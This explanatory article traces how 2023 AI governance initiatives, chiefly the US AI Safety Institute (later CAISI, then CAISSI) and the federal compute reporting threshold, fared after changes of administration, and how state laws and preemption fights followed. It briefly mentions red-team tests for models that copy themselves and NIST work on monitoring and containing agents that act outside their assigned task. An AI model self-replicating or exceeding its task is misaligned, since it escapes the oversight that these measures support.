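# Political turnover and the robustness of AI governance goals

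## What is a robust AI governance goal, and which goals looked robust in 2023?

AI governance covers the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much research in the field concerns future systems that could match or exceed people at most intellectual work, and the danger that people lose control of them or use them to do great harm. Nobody knows when such systems will arrive or how hard it will be to make them safe. Researchers and funders have therefore looked for policies that would help in many possible futures, and in 2023 several governments adopted policies that seemed to do so. Some of those governments have since lost office, while in other countries ministers stayed in office but changed their goals.

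### Choosing a goal under uncertainty

An *intermediate goal* is a nearer-term aim, such as creating a testing institute, that people pursue because it should improve the outcome of advanced AI. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* places such goals between a broad aim, like reducing the risk of a catastrophic AI accident, and a particular project. It gives the development of better or cheaper malaria vaccines as a comparable goal in global health.

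Picking these goals is harder than it sounds, because achieving one might make things worse. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which the American grantmaker published around the end of 2020, gives regulation as an example. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or they might shift AI development to states with lower safety standards. The post's term for this is "sign uncertainty", and a small calculation shows what it costs. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing:

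0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units, or one unit per $25,000.

Now suppose that a third of those harmless failures would do harm instead, at −100 units each:

0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20 units, or one unit per $50,000.

The chance of a large success is the same in both cases, but the grant is now worth half as much. Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of favoured intermediate goals at that time.

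A *robust goal* does acceptably well in every scenario considered, not only in the likeliest one. To find one, analysts begin with *strategic parameters*, which are features of the world that affect which policies make sense. Two that come up constantly are AI timelines (estimates of how soon advanced AI will arrive) and the difficulty of alignment (how hard it will be to make such systems pursue the goals that people intend). *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds little scientific consensus on the difficulty of alignment, and cites Anthropic, a leading AI company, for the view that safe development could prove anything from very easy to impossible.

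Combining values of two or more parameters produces a *scenario matrix*. With two values for each parameter the matrix has four cells. A *robustness screen* then scores each goal in each cell and keeps the goals that do acceptably in all of them. If u(g, s) is the score of goal g in scenario s, and t is the lowest acceptable score, the screen keeps g when

min over all s of u(g, s) ≥ t.

The scores below are invented, on a scale from −3 (very harmful) to +3 (very helpful), to show the arithmetic.

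| Goal | Short timelines, easy alignment | Short timelines, hard alignment | Long timelines, easy alignment | Long timelines, hard alignment | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public institute that tests AI models | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| Ten-year alignment research programme | 0 | 0 | +2 | +3 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Subsidies to speed up AI development | +2 | −3 | +2 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

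With a pass mark of +1, only the testing institute passes. The research programme has the higher average if all four cells are equally likely, but it fails because its results come too late when timelines are short. It would also pass if the mark were 0, so the result depends heavily on what the analyst counts as acceptable. The parameters can also interact. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes short timelines, together with the race between companies, among six reasons why alignment is hard, because short timelines leave researchers so little time. On that view, the cell with short timelines and easy alignment deserves less weight than the other three.

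A larger gap in the grid is that neither timelines nor alignment difficulty accounts for the possibility that a later government closes the institute. Every +1 in the institute's row assumes that the institute still exists and still tests models when advanced AI arrives. If it has been closed, its score falls to 0 in all four cells and it fails the screen it had passed.

### Turnover and reversal

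Two kinds of political change can produce this result. *Political turnover* is a change in who governs, through an election, a resignation or a new appointment. *Ideological reversal* is a change in what a government wants from AI policy, whether or not the people in office have changed.

Britain's recent history helps separate political turnover from policy reversal. In July 2024 the Labour Party defeated the Conservatives, who had founded the country's AI Safety Institute, but the incoming ministers kept it, so turnover brought little reversal. In February 2025 the same Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more weight on crime and national security. That shift may be too small to call a reversal, but the government's aims changed without an election and under the same technology secretary. In the United States, turnover and reversal came together in January 2025,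 so that case is vivid but makes it hard to tell the two apart.

The distinction is useful in practice because reversals, unlike elections, don't follow a schedule, so an analyst who plans only for turnover could miss them.

### What experts favoured

Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities to find out which intermediate goals informed people preferred. In October and November 2022 the think tank sent a questionnaire to 229 people whom it believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance work motivated by the very long-term future, and 107 of them (47%) replied. It asked about five things:

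- the respondent's "theory of victory", meaning the main plan by which humanity could manage advanced AI and get lasting good outcomes
- how the respondent would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals
- what other intermediate goals the respondent would suggest
- how high the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is
- when transformative AI will arrive.

*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023), an online post from 17 March, describes the survey's questions and gives the number of replies, but no ratings for any of the 53 goals. Readers had to request access to a folder with a summary of the results. By July 2023, MichaelA had opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept a policy on how readers may share its contents. The replies predate ChatGPT and the surge of political interest in AI that came with it, which made many of these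 goals look attainable.

A month after that announcement, Muehlhauser (2023) published an open list, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, of measures he thought would improve the odds of a good outcome. Luke Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board, but he gave the list as his personal opinion. Several items anticipated what governments did later that year: safety testing of the most advanced models, partly by an independent auditor; tracking and licensing of their development, so that government could see what companies were building; strict information security; and mandatory reporting of AI incidents. The list also included government tracking of advanced chips and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly.

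Muehlhauser did not claim that any of these were robust. He warned that each could turn out to do net harm and that none had received enough scrutiny. He also noted that the political landscape can change quickly and unexpectedly, though in context he seems to have been thinking more about ideas becoming feasible than about ideas becoming infeasible. On international rules, he had seen no proposal for a new global institution that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He guessed that it would be better for the United States to act first and then persuade other countries, but this approach would expose every country that followed to American political risk.

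The list had already met opposition. A commenter on Lizka's (2023) repost, *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*, passed on the economist Tyler Cowen's reaction. Cowen accepted some of the ideas, but he thought security features built into chips looked like a plan for total surveillance of computers, and wrote, "I hope the country rises up against such ideas". Another commenter opened betting markets on whether the United States would adopt each measure by 2028, but not on how long a measure would last.

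The survey with the most detailed public figures is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and most of the others in academia or civil society. They rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The term covered companies trying to build AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Microsoft and Meta.

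Agreement was very high. The average statement won the support of 85.2% of respondents, and the mean rating across all 50 was 1.39. Seven practices reached 98%:

- assessing a model's risks before deployment
- evaluating models for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning outside audits of models
- red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws
- restricting how people can use a powerful model
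- monitoring deployed systems and their uses
- reviewing research internally for possible harms before publication.

Support was weaker for some of the practices that gave the state a role. Registering large training runs with a state body scored 1.1, and notifying a state body before deployment scored 0.9. Company staff averaged 0.5 on notification and academics 1.5, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues speculated that respondents hesitated over registration because the statement did not specify which state body would be involved. A general dislike of government involvement explains the scores less well, because reporting accidents and near misses to state bodies and other companies scored 1.7.

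These numbers are better evidence of what a particular group of people thought was good practice than of which goals are robust. The researchers chose respondents for their expertise and availability, did not ask for reasons, and suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement. The statements also gave no dates, so one respondent may have been thinking of the next year and another of the period just before human-level AI.

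Neither survey included a question about whether a practice would outlast the government that encouraged it. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reprinted the complete list of statements in June 2023, and none of them addresses this. Rethink Priorities' five topics don't include it either, though a respondent could have raised it under "theory of victory". GovAI also held a workshop on obstacles to best practice on 5 May 2023. The suggestions that Schuett and colleagues reported include racing between companies, antitrust law, fear of liability and disagreement over timelines, but not a change of government. Their simple model of how good practice becomes law runs from company experiments through best practices and technical standards to legislation, with no step for repeal. That is a reasonable simplification for a study of company conduct, but it becomes a problem when someone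 reads 98% agreement as a sign that a policy can be relied on to last.

### The initiatives of 2023

Both Republicans and Democrats showed interest in regulating AI in 2023. Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* mentions both the guiding principles that Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced in June and the action that Joe Biden's Democratic administration took in October. The discussion below returns repeatedly to four initiatives from the second half of that year.

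- **21 July: the White House commitments.** Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the Biden administration, among other things, to test models before release and protect them from theft. Testing would catch dangerous models if there were any and cost little if there were none, and the promises needed no new law.
- **30 October: executive order 14110.** Biden directed federal agencies to act on AI and required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, a *compute reporting threshold* that no known model had then crossed. Whether progress turned out fast or slow, the government would learn of the largest projects while they were under way.
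- **1–2 November: the Bletchley summit.** Britain brought together 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union, and all of them signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Governments that already talk to one another can respond to either a sudden emergency or a gradual one.
- **1–2 November: the first safety institutes.** The United States and Britain each announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and study their risks. An institute of this kind would produce evidence on the very things the grid treats as unknown, namely how capable AI systems are becoming and how hard they are to control.

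### Four things that can change separately

Asking whether an initiative "survived" a change of government usually gets a muddled answer, because some parts of an initiative can survive without the others. Besides its *name*, an initiative has a *legal basis*, which is the statute, order, ministerial decision or mere promise that gives it authority. Its *mandate* is what it is supposed to do, and its *working function* is what people do in practice, such as running tests or reading reports from companies.

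Any of these can change without the others. A president can revoke an order while the office it created keeps testing models under its parent agency's general powers. A legislature can leave a statute in place but cut the budget until nobody is left to enforce it. A new name may signal a new mandate, or it may protect the old one from hostile attention. *Durability*, meaning how long a policy stays in force and keeps working after the people who made it have left, therefore depends on both its legal basis and its working function.

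At the end of 2023 the four initiatives stood as follows.

| Initiative | Legal basis | Name | Mandate | Working function to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | None; public promises | Voluntary AI commitments | Test models, share information on risks, protect models from theft | Companies test and disclose as promised |
| Compute reporting | Executive order, using powers under the Defense Production Act | Executive order 14110 | Collect reports on the largest training runs | Officials receive reports and use them |
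| International summit | Non-binding declaration | AI Safety Summit | Build a shared understanding of risks from advanced AI | Governments keep meeting and act on what they agree |
| Safety institutes | Government decisions | AI Safety Institute | Test advanced models and study their risks | Staff have access to models and publish or pass on findings |

The legal column shows the least support, because no legislature had passed a law written for any of the four goals. A successor who disliked one could therefore end it without a vote.

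## What happened to the US AI Safety Institute after the 2025 change of administration?

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, but the AI Safety Institute stayed open. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce that could keep testing models without a presidential order. The institute has since had two new names, a rewritten list of tasks and a series of leaders who served only briefly. It still tests AI models, but the public now learns much less about the results.

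### Two changes of name

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He explained the change in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, saying that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations" and that innovators would no longer face such limits.

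The second change came from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, and had little to do with the center itself. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The official reason is that today's systems have outgrown the old term. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* gives a different reason, that the White House wanted to improve the image of a technology many Americans had come to dislike. The subject matter stayed the same because the order defines SI as whatever the law already calls AI, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains.

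NIST edited its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*, the next day. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the center's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), on 12 October, so the change came in the two weeks after the order. Other parts of government also changed names. The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office on 13 November and, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), kept the office's programmes running as before. The 2026 renaming is therefore poor evidence of what the administration thinks about testing AI models. The 2025 renaming is better evidence because it came with a new list of tasks.

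### From safety to security and competition

The original institute set out to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring companies and researchers together in a consortium, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It also worked on standards for transparency, robustness and reliability. Some of its work already concerned national security. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the stated purpose of a federal loan that predates the renaming was to develop good practice in risk management and to test models for "dual-use capabilities", meaning abilities that people could use for harm as well as good.

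Lutnick's statement set six tasks, and three of them continue this earlier work:

- writing guidelines and helping industry to develop voluntary standards
- making voluntary agreements with developers, and testing models for abilities that may threaten national security
- coordinating tests with other federal agencies, including the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

The other three tasks reflect the new administration's priorities. The center was to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and track the adoption of foreign systems. It was to search adversaries' models for backdoors (hidden ways to control or enter a system) and covert foreign influence. It was also to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and work for American dominance of international standards. This last task departs most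 from the US approach in 2023, when the country helped launch an international effort on AI safety.

The word "safety" appears in none of the six. The statement also directs the center towards "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Many supporters of the original institute worried most that people might lose control of a future system. Nobody can demonstrate such an event in advance, so a narrow reading of the statement excludes it.

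The tasks stayed almost the same after the 2026 name change. In late November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed the same six in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that it mentions NIST staff in two places where the earlier list mentioned NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

The technical work is broader than a narrow reading of the tasks suggests. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 prompted a workshop with more than 400 participants, after which NIST published plans in November 2026 for handling AI incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a planned document on highly capable agents that act outside their assigned task during training or testing, and a working group on how to monitor and contain such agents. This is research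 on loss of control. The same month, the center asked for public comments, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on draft guidance about measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system increases what its user can do.

### Leaders and staff

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left within weeks of Trump's return. The more damaging turnover at the top came in 2026. In April the center hired Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, and the White House removed him after four days in the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the center still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was also its acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S.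 Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

Losses among lower-level staff are harder to measure. The Associated Press reported departures without giving a number, and Transformer reports only that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. Some of the original expertise remained. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still at the center in July 2026 as head of AI safety.

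The White House has also become more involved with the staff who stayed. In the spring of 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. In October, CNA relayed a report that three senior people from the center would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, because coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

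Critics fear that political staff could change or bury the center's findings if technology companies dislike them. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could be right, since an evaluator can gain influence over decisions while losing its freedom to publish.

### Money

Published figures for the center's budget differ because they cover different things. The US fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026.

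| Fiscal year | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | Initial budget |
| 2025 | About $5 million | Half of a two-year federal loan, leaving out regular funding |
| 2026 | About $15 million | $10 million from Congress, plus the other half of the loan |
| 2027 | $27 million | The president's request: $11 million to continue existing work and $16 million to expand it |

The 2024 figure comes from EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki, and is less reliable than the other figures, which come from IFP. The loan totalled $10 million and came from a fund that helps agencies modernise their technology.

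The Associated Press puts the center's annual budget at $10 million and Transformer puts it at $15 million because only Transformer's figure includes the loan. This also explains most of the gap between their comparisons with Britain, whose institute has about eight times the American budget according to the Associated Press and almost six times according to Transformer.

The request for 2027 suggests that the administration does not want the center to decline. It would nearly double the 2026 budget and pay for faster testing of the most advanced systems and for evaluations of Chinese models. The amount is close to the $26 million that IFP estimates for a limited version of the center, which could run basic tests but would have to neglect many of its other tasks. IFP puts the cost of doing everything in the AI Action Plan at $84 million. The request is only a proposal, however, and the Associated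 Press was still reporting $10 million a year in November 2026. Without the loan or an increase from Congress, the center would be back to its 2024 funding, with far more capable models to test.

### The testing agreements

The center depends on companies for access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, which gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. No law required either company to sign, and the change of administration did not require them to stop providing access.

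On 5 May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Such agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, allow officials to test models before public release, study them afterwards and carry out joint research. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, because when a model refuses dangerous requests, testers learn little about what it could do if someone got round the refusals. Testing can also take place in classified settings, which goes beyond the unclassified evaluations in Lutnick's list. Experts from other agencies contribute through a task force called TRAINS, which the institute set up under Biden in November 2024. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

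NIST added that it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. The announcement doesn't name the partners, though OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely candidates. It also doesn't describe the revised terms, so it is hard to tell whether the renegotiation narrowed the tests or mainly updated the agreements' wording to match the new mandate.

The programme now had agreements with five companies, up from two, but it soon began to make less information public. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, as Transformer reported. By August members of Congress were asking why. In late November the center's page still listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on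 16 June, so either the halt came in late June or it did not cover that report.

The tests may matter less inside government too. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The center seems to have tested one of them only days earlier, but according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the center's results had little influence. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable also suggest that the center's tests matter less, since they credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. However, the center may have reported its findings privately.

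### Bills to put the center into law

Members of both parties have proposed establishing the center in law, which would make it harder for a later secretary to close it. Three proposals would protect it to different degrees.

Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require NIST to establish the center if Congress provides the money. The April 2026 text would restore "safety" to the center's purposes, alongside security and reliability, and would set up a confidential way to report breaches of scientific integrity. It authorizes $10 million for fiscal 2027. The center would have no regulatory power, companies would not have to share their data, and no government body could use the data they did share to regulate them. The section would expire after six years. It also does not require test results to be published, so it would not have prevented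 the halt of June 2026.

The AI Security and Innovation Act got further. The House Science Committee considered and amended it in the last week of June 2026. According to Transformer, it would write the center's current work into law, authorise $20 million and commission a study on moving the center out of NIST. Some members wanted more money, but House rules barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

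The most ambitious proposal is the Great American AI Act, drafted by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would authorise $100 million, in line with what Obernolte thinks the center needs each year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. One section would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing the private organisations that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its advice. The draft would also have federal law override state laws on the same subject (preemption), which most Democrats thought too broad. In July 2026 the sponsors had not introduced the full bill and were trying to pass parts of it separately.

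None of the three had become law by then. Any bill that this Congress fails to pass before it ends in early January 2027 will have to start again in the next one. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress must still provide the money each year.

### Did the institute survive?

In June 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the change to the US AI Safety Institute as a continuation of its core mission under a new name. MacKenzie described it that way in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Much of what followed supports this view. The center stayed in the same agency, kept some leading technical staff, tested dozens of models and signed up more companies.

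The alternative reading is that the staff and their methods survived inside an institution with a different purpose. Carvao (2025), writing the day after Lutnick's announcement, accepted that the commitment to standards remained but saw the emphasis move from safety to "secure innovation". The task of opposing foreign regulation, the removal of Burns and the end of published assessments all fit this reading well.

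For the first year, MacKenzie's reading looks stronger. The mandate had changed, but an evaluator looking for biological or cyber risks does much the same work whether the purpose is safety or security. By late 2026 the second reading fits better, and may even be too generous, since some staff have also left. Most of the damage to the center's work came more than a year after the inauguration, under the same administration that had chosen to keep the center.

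| Part | End of 2023 | November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision, with no statute of its own | Commerce Department decision | Survived, but no stronger |
| Name | AI Safety Institute | CAISSI | Changed twice |
| Mandate | Test advanced models and study their risks | Test for security risks, assess foreign models, oppose foreign regulation | Partly survived |
| Working function | Just starting | Testing and guidance continue; publication of assessments has largely stopped | Partly survived, and weaker since mid-2026 |

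On the invented scale used earlier, the real center now belongs somewhere between 0 (a closed institute) and +1 (a working one). It would pass a screen that requires only that it do no harm, but not one that requires the full benefit its supporters expected in 2023.

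## What happened to the compute reporting threshold, and did state law replace it?

Unlike the AI Safety Institute, the duty to report large training runs depended on Biden's executive order, and it ended the day Trump revoked the order. By then the Commerce Department had conducted one mandatory survey of AI companies and had proposed, but not finalized, a rule requiring quarterly reports. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most advanced models. The threshold of 10^26 operations now appears in state law and in bills in Congress, but the duties attached to it mostly differ from those under the order.

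### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were building "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These are large, general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon. The companies had to describe:

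- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, including tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The order set temporary thresholds and required Commerce to update them.

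| What triggered a report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Training a model on most kinds of data | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations |
| Having a computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, with links faster than 100 Gbit/s |

A cluster exactly at its threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general model threshold in

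10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training runs chips below their maximum speed, and at 40% of that maximum the same run would take about 29 days. At full speed, the same cluster would pass the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, so that threshold could cover projects that would not be considered large in other fields.

Computation is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. It is also a crude measure of danger, because it directly measures only the size of a project. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds.

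The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president ensure industry can supply the country's defence. It allows the government to demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, and it expressly covers studies of what American industry can do. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, points out that the reach of these powers depends on what counts as "national defense". The Commerce Department argued that arms makers were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know who could supply advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure.

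The duty was only to report. No company needed permission to train or release a model.

### One survey and an unfinished rule

Companies did file reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. BIS later confirmed in the Federal Register (2024) that it had collected information through the survey, but didn't say how many companies replied. The Defense Production Act keeps the answers confidential, so outsiders can't tell what officials learned or whether they used it.

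The survey probably produced more information about plans and computing clusters than about finished models. In September 2024, BIS still thought the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and it estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the model and cluster thresholds.

A single survey goes out of date quickly, so BIS wanted regular reports. It released a proposed rule on 9 September 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024). The process would have had four steps:

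1. Each quarter, a company would tell BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including anything it planned for the next six months.
2. BIS would send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify a complete one.
4. A company that no longer had anything to report would confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

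A developer planning a training run for September would therefore have had to declare it by 15 April. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if 15 companies reported. The proposal also dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre, which would have brought in training spread across several sites. However, it raised the minimum link speed to 300 Gbit/s. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

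Public comments closed on 11 October. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Trump's revocation of Biden's order then halted the rulemaking. As a result, no quarterly reports came due.

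The fate of another BIS rule suggests that working faster would not have been enough to preserve the reporting threshold. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which used the 10^26 figure to control exports of unpublished model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. That rule outlasted the order by less than four months. On 13 May, two days before it would have taken effect, Commerce began to rescind it and told officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Formally removing a rule takes longer than revoking an order, but an administration can stop enforcing a rule almost at once.

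### What the revocation ended and what it left

Trump revoked Biden's order along with many others. The opening of the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cites only general reasons, the previous administration's "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices", and does not mention AI. Trump had already promised during the campaign to rescind the order and had criticised Biden's AI rules as heavy-handed and bad for innovation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Three days after the revocation he signed executive order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order.

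Much of that work was already complete. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told IAPP that finished recommendations and reports would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced them. Guidance written under the order can remain available without it, but a reporting requirement needs someone with the authority to demand the next report. Biden's separate January 2025 order on data centres also survived that day. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, suggests that Trump may have kept it because he wanted the industry to grow.

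The revocation also didn't change the Defense Production Act, so a president could again tell Commerce to survey AI companies under it, as long as Congress keeps that power in force.

### The state laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and both put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

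| | Revoked federal duty | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of planned training runs | Yes | No | No |
| Reports on computing clusters | Yes | No | No |
| Lower threshold for biological models | Yes | No | No |
| Published safety plan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
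| Largest civil penalty | None in the order | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

With SB 315, Illinois is the third state to have a frontier safety law. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that analysts at the law firm DLA Piper thought a June 2026 federal draft drew on all three state laws.

In some ways the state laws require more than Biden did. They let the public see how a company says it manages severe risks, and California protects employees who report dangers. But under the federal duty, officials were meant to learn about a large project months before it produced a model. California requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model, after training has ended. The state's closest match to the federal duty requires large developers to regularly send its Office of Emergency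 Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Officials who read these summaries may learn about a model before its release, but they will not learn that a company plans a much larger one or where it is building the computing cluster.

The federal and California thresholds use the same number but count compute differently. BIS proposed to count each training run separately, while California adds later fine-tuning to the original training, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting up the work. Commerce could have changed the federal threshold by itself, whereas in California a state department can recommend a new definition but the legislature has to enact it. A new governor therefore can't change California's threshold alone, but correcting it is also slower.

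A state also lacks some federal powers. It cannot use the Defense Production Act to inspect companies across the country, and it does not control exports of chips or model weights. Biden's order had also told the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. That proposal relied on the president's emergency economic powers, which no governor has. California can regulate many of the leading developers because they have their headquarters or customers there, but it may not be able to reach a company with no business in the state. Congress can also override state requirements.

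### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress has considered preempting state AI laws several times. In 2025 Republican senator Ted Cruz proposed that states enforcing AI laws lose federal funding for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, to remove the measure from the budget bill (Butler, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, 2025). An attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

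Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Executive order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge these laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation already overrides conflicting state laws. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel a state law. By late November, neither the order nor the commission's statement had led to a court ruling.

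Federal pressure may still have had an effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026 while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending, although the state may have had other reasons. The evidence is clearer in Utah, where a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed a bill that used the 10^26 threshold and required published safety plans and incident reports. It passed a House committee without dissent but died after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's Republican leader, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, so opposing the White House on this does not seem to have hurt him.

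In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). States could keep general laws against fraud and laws to protect children. Blackburn's draft from the same month was narrower and would override only state laws that conflicted with it (Mondaq, *Congress Takes Aim At AI*).

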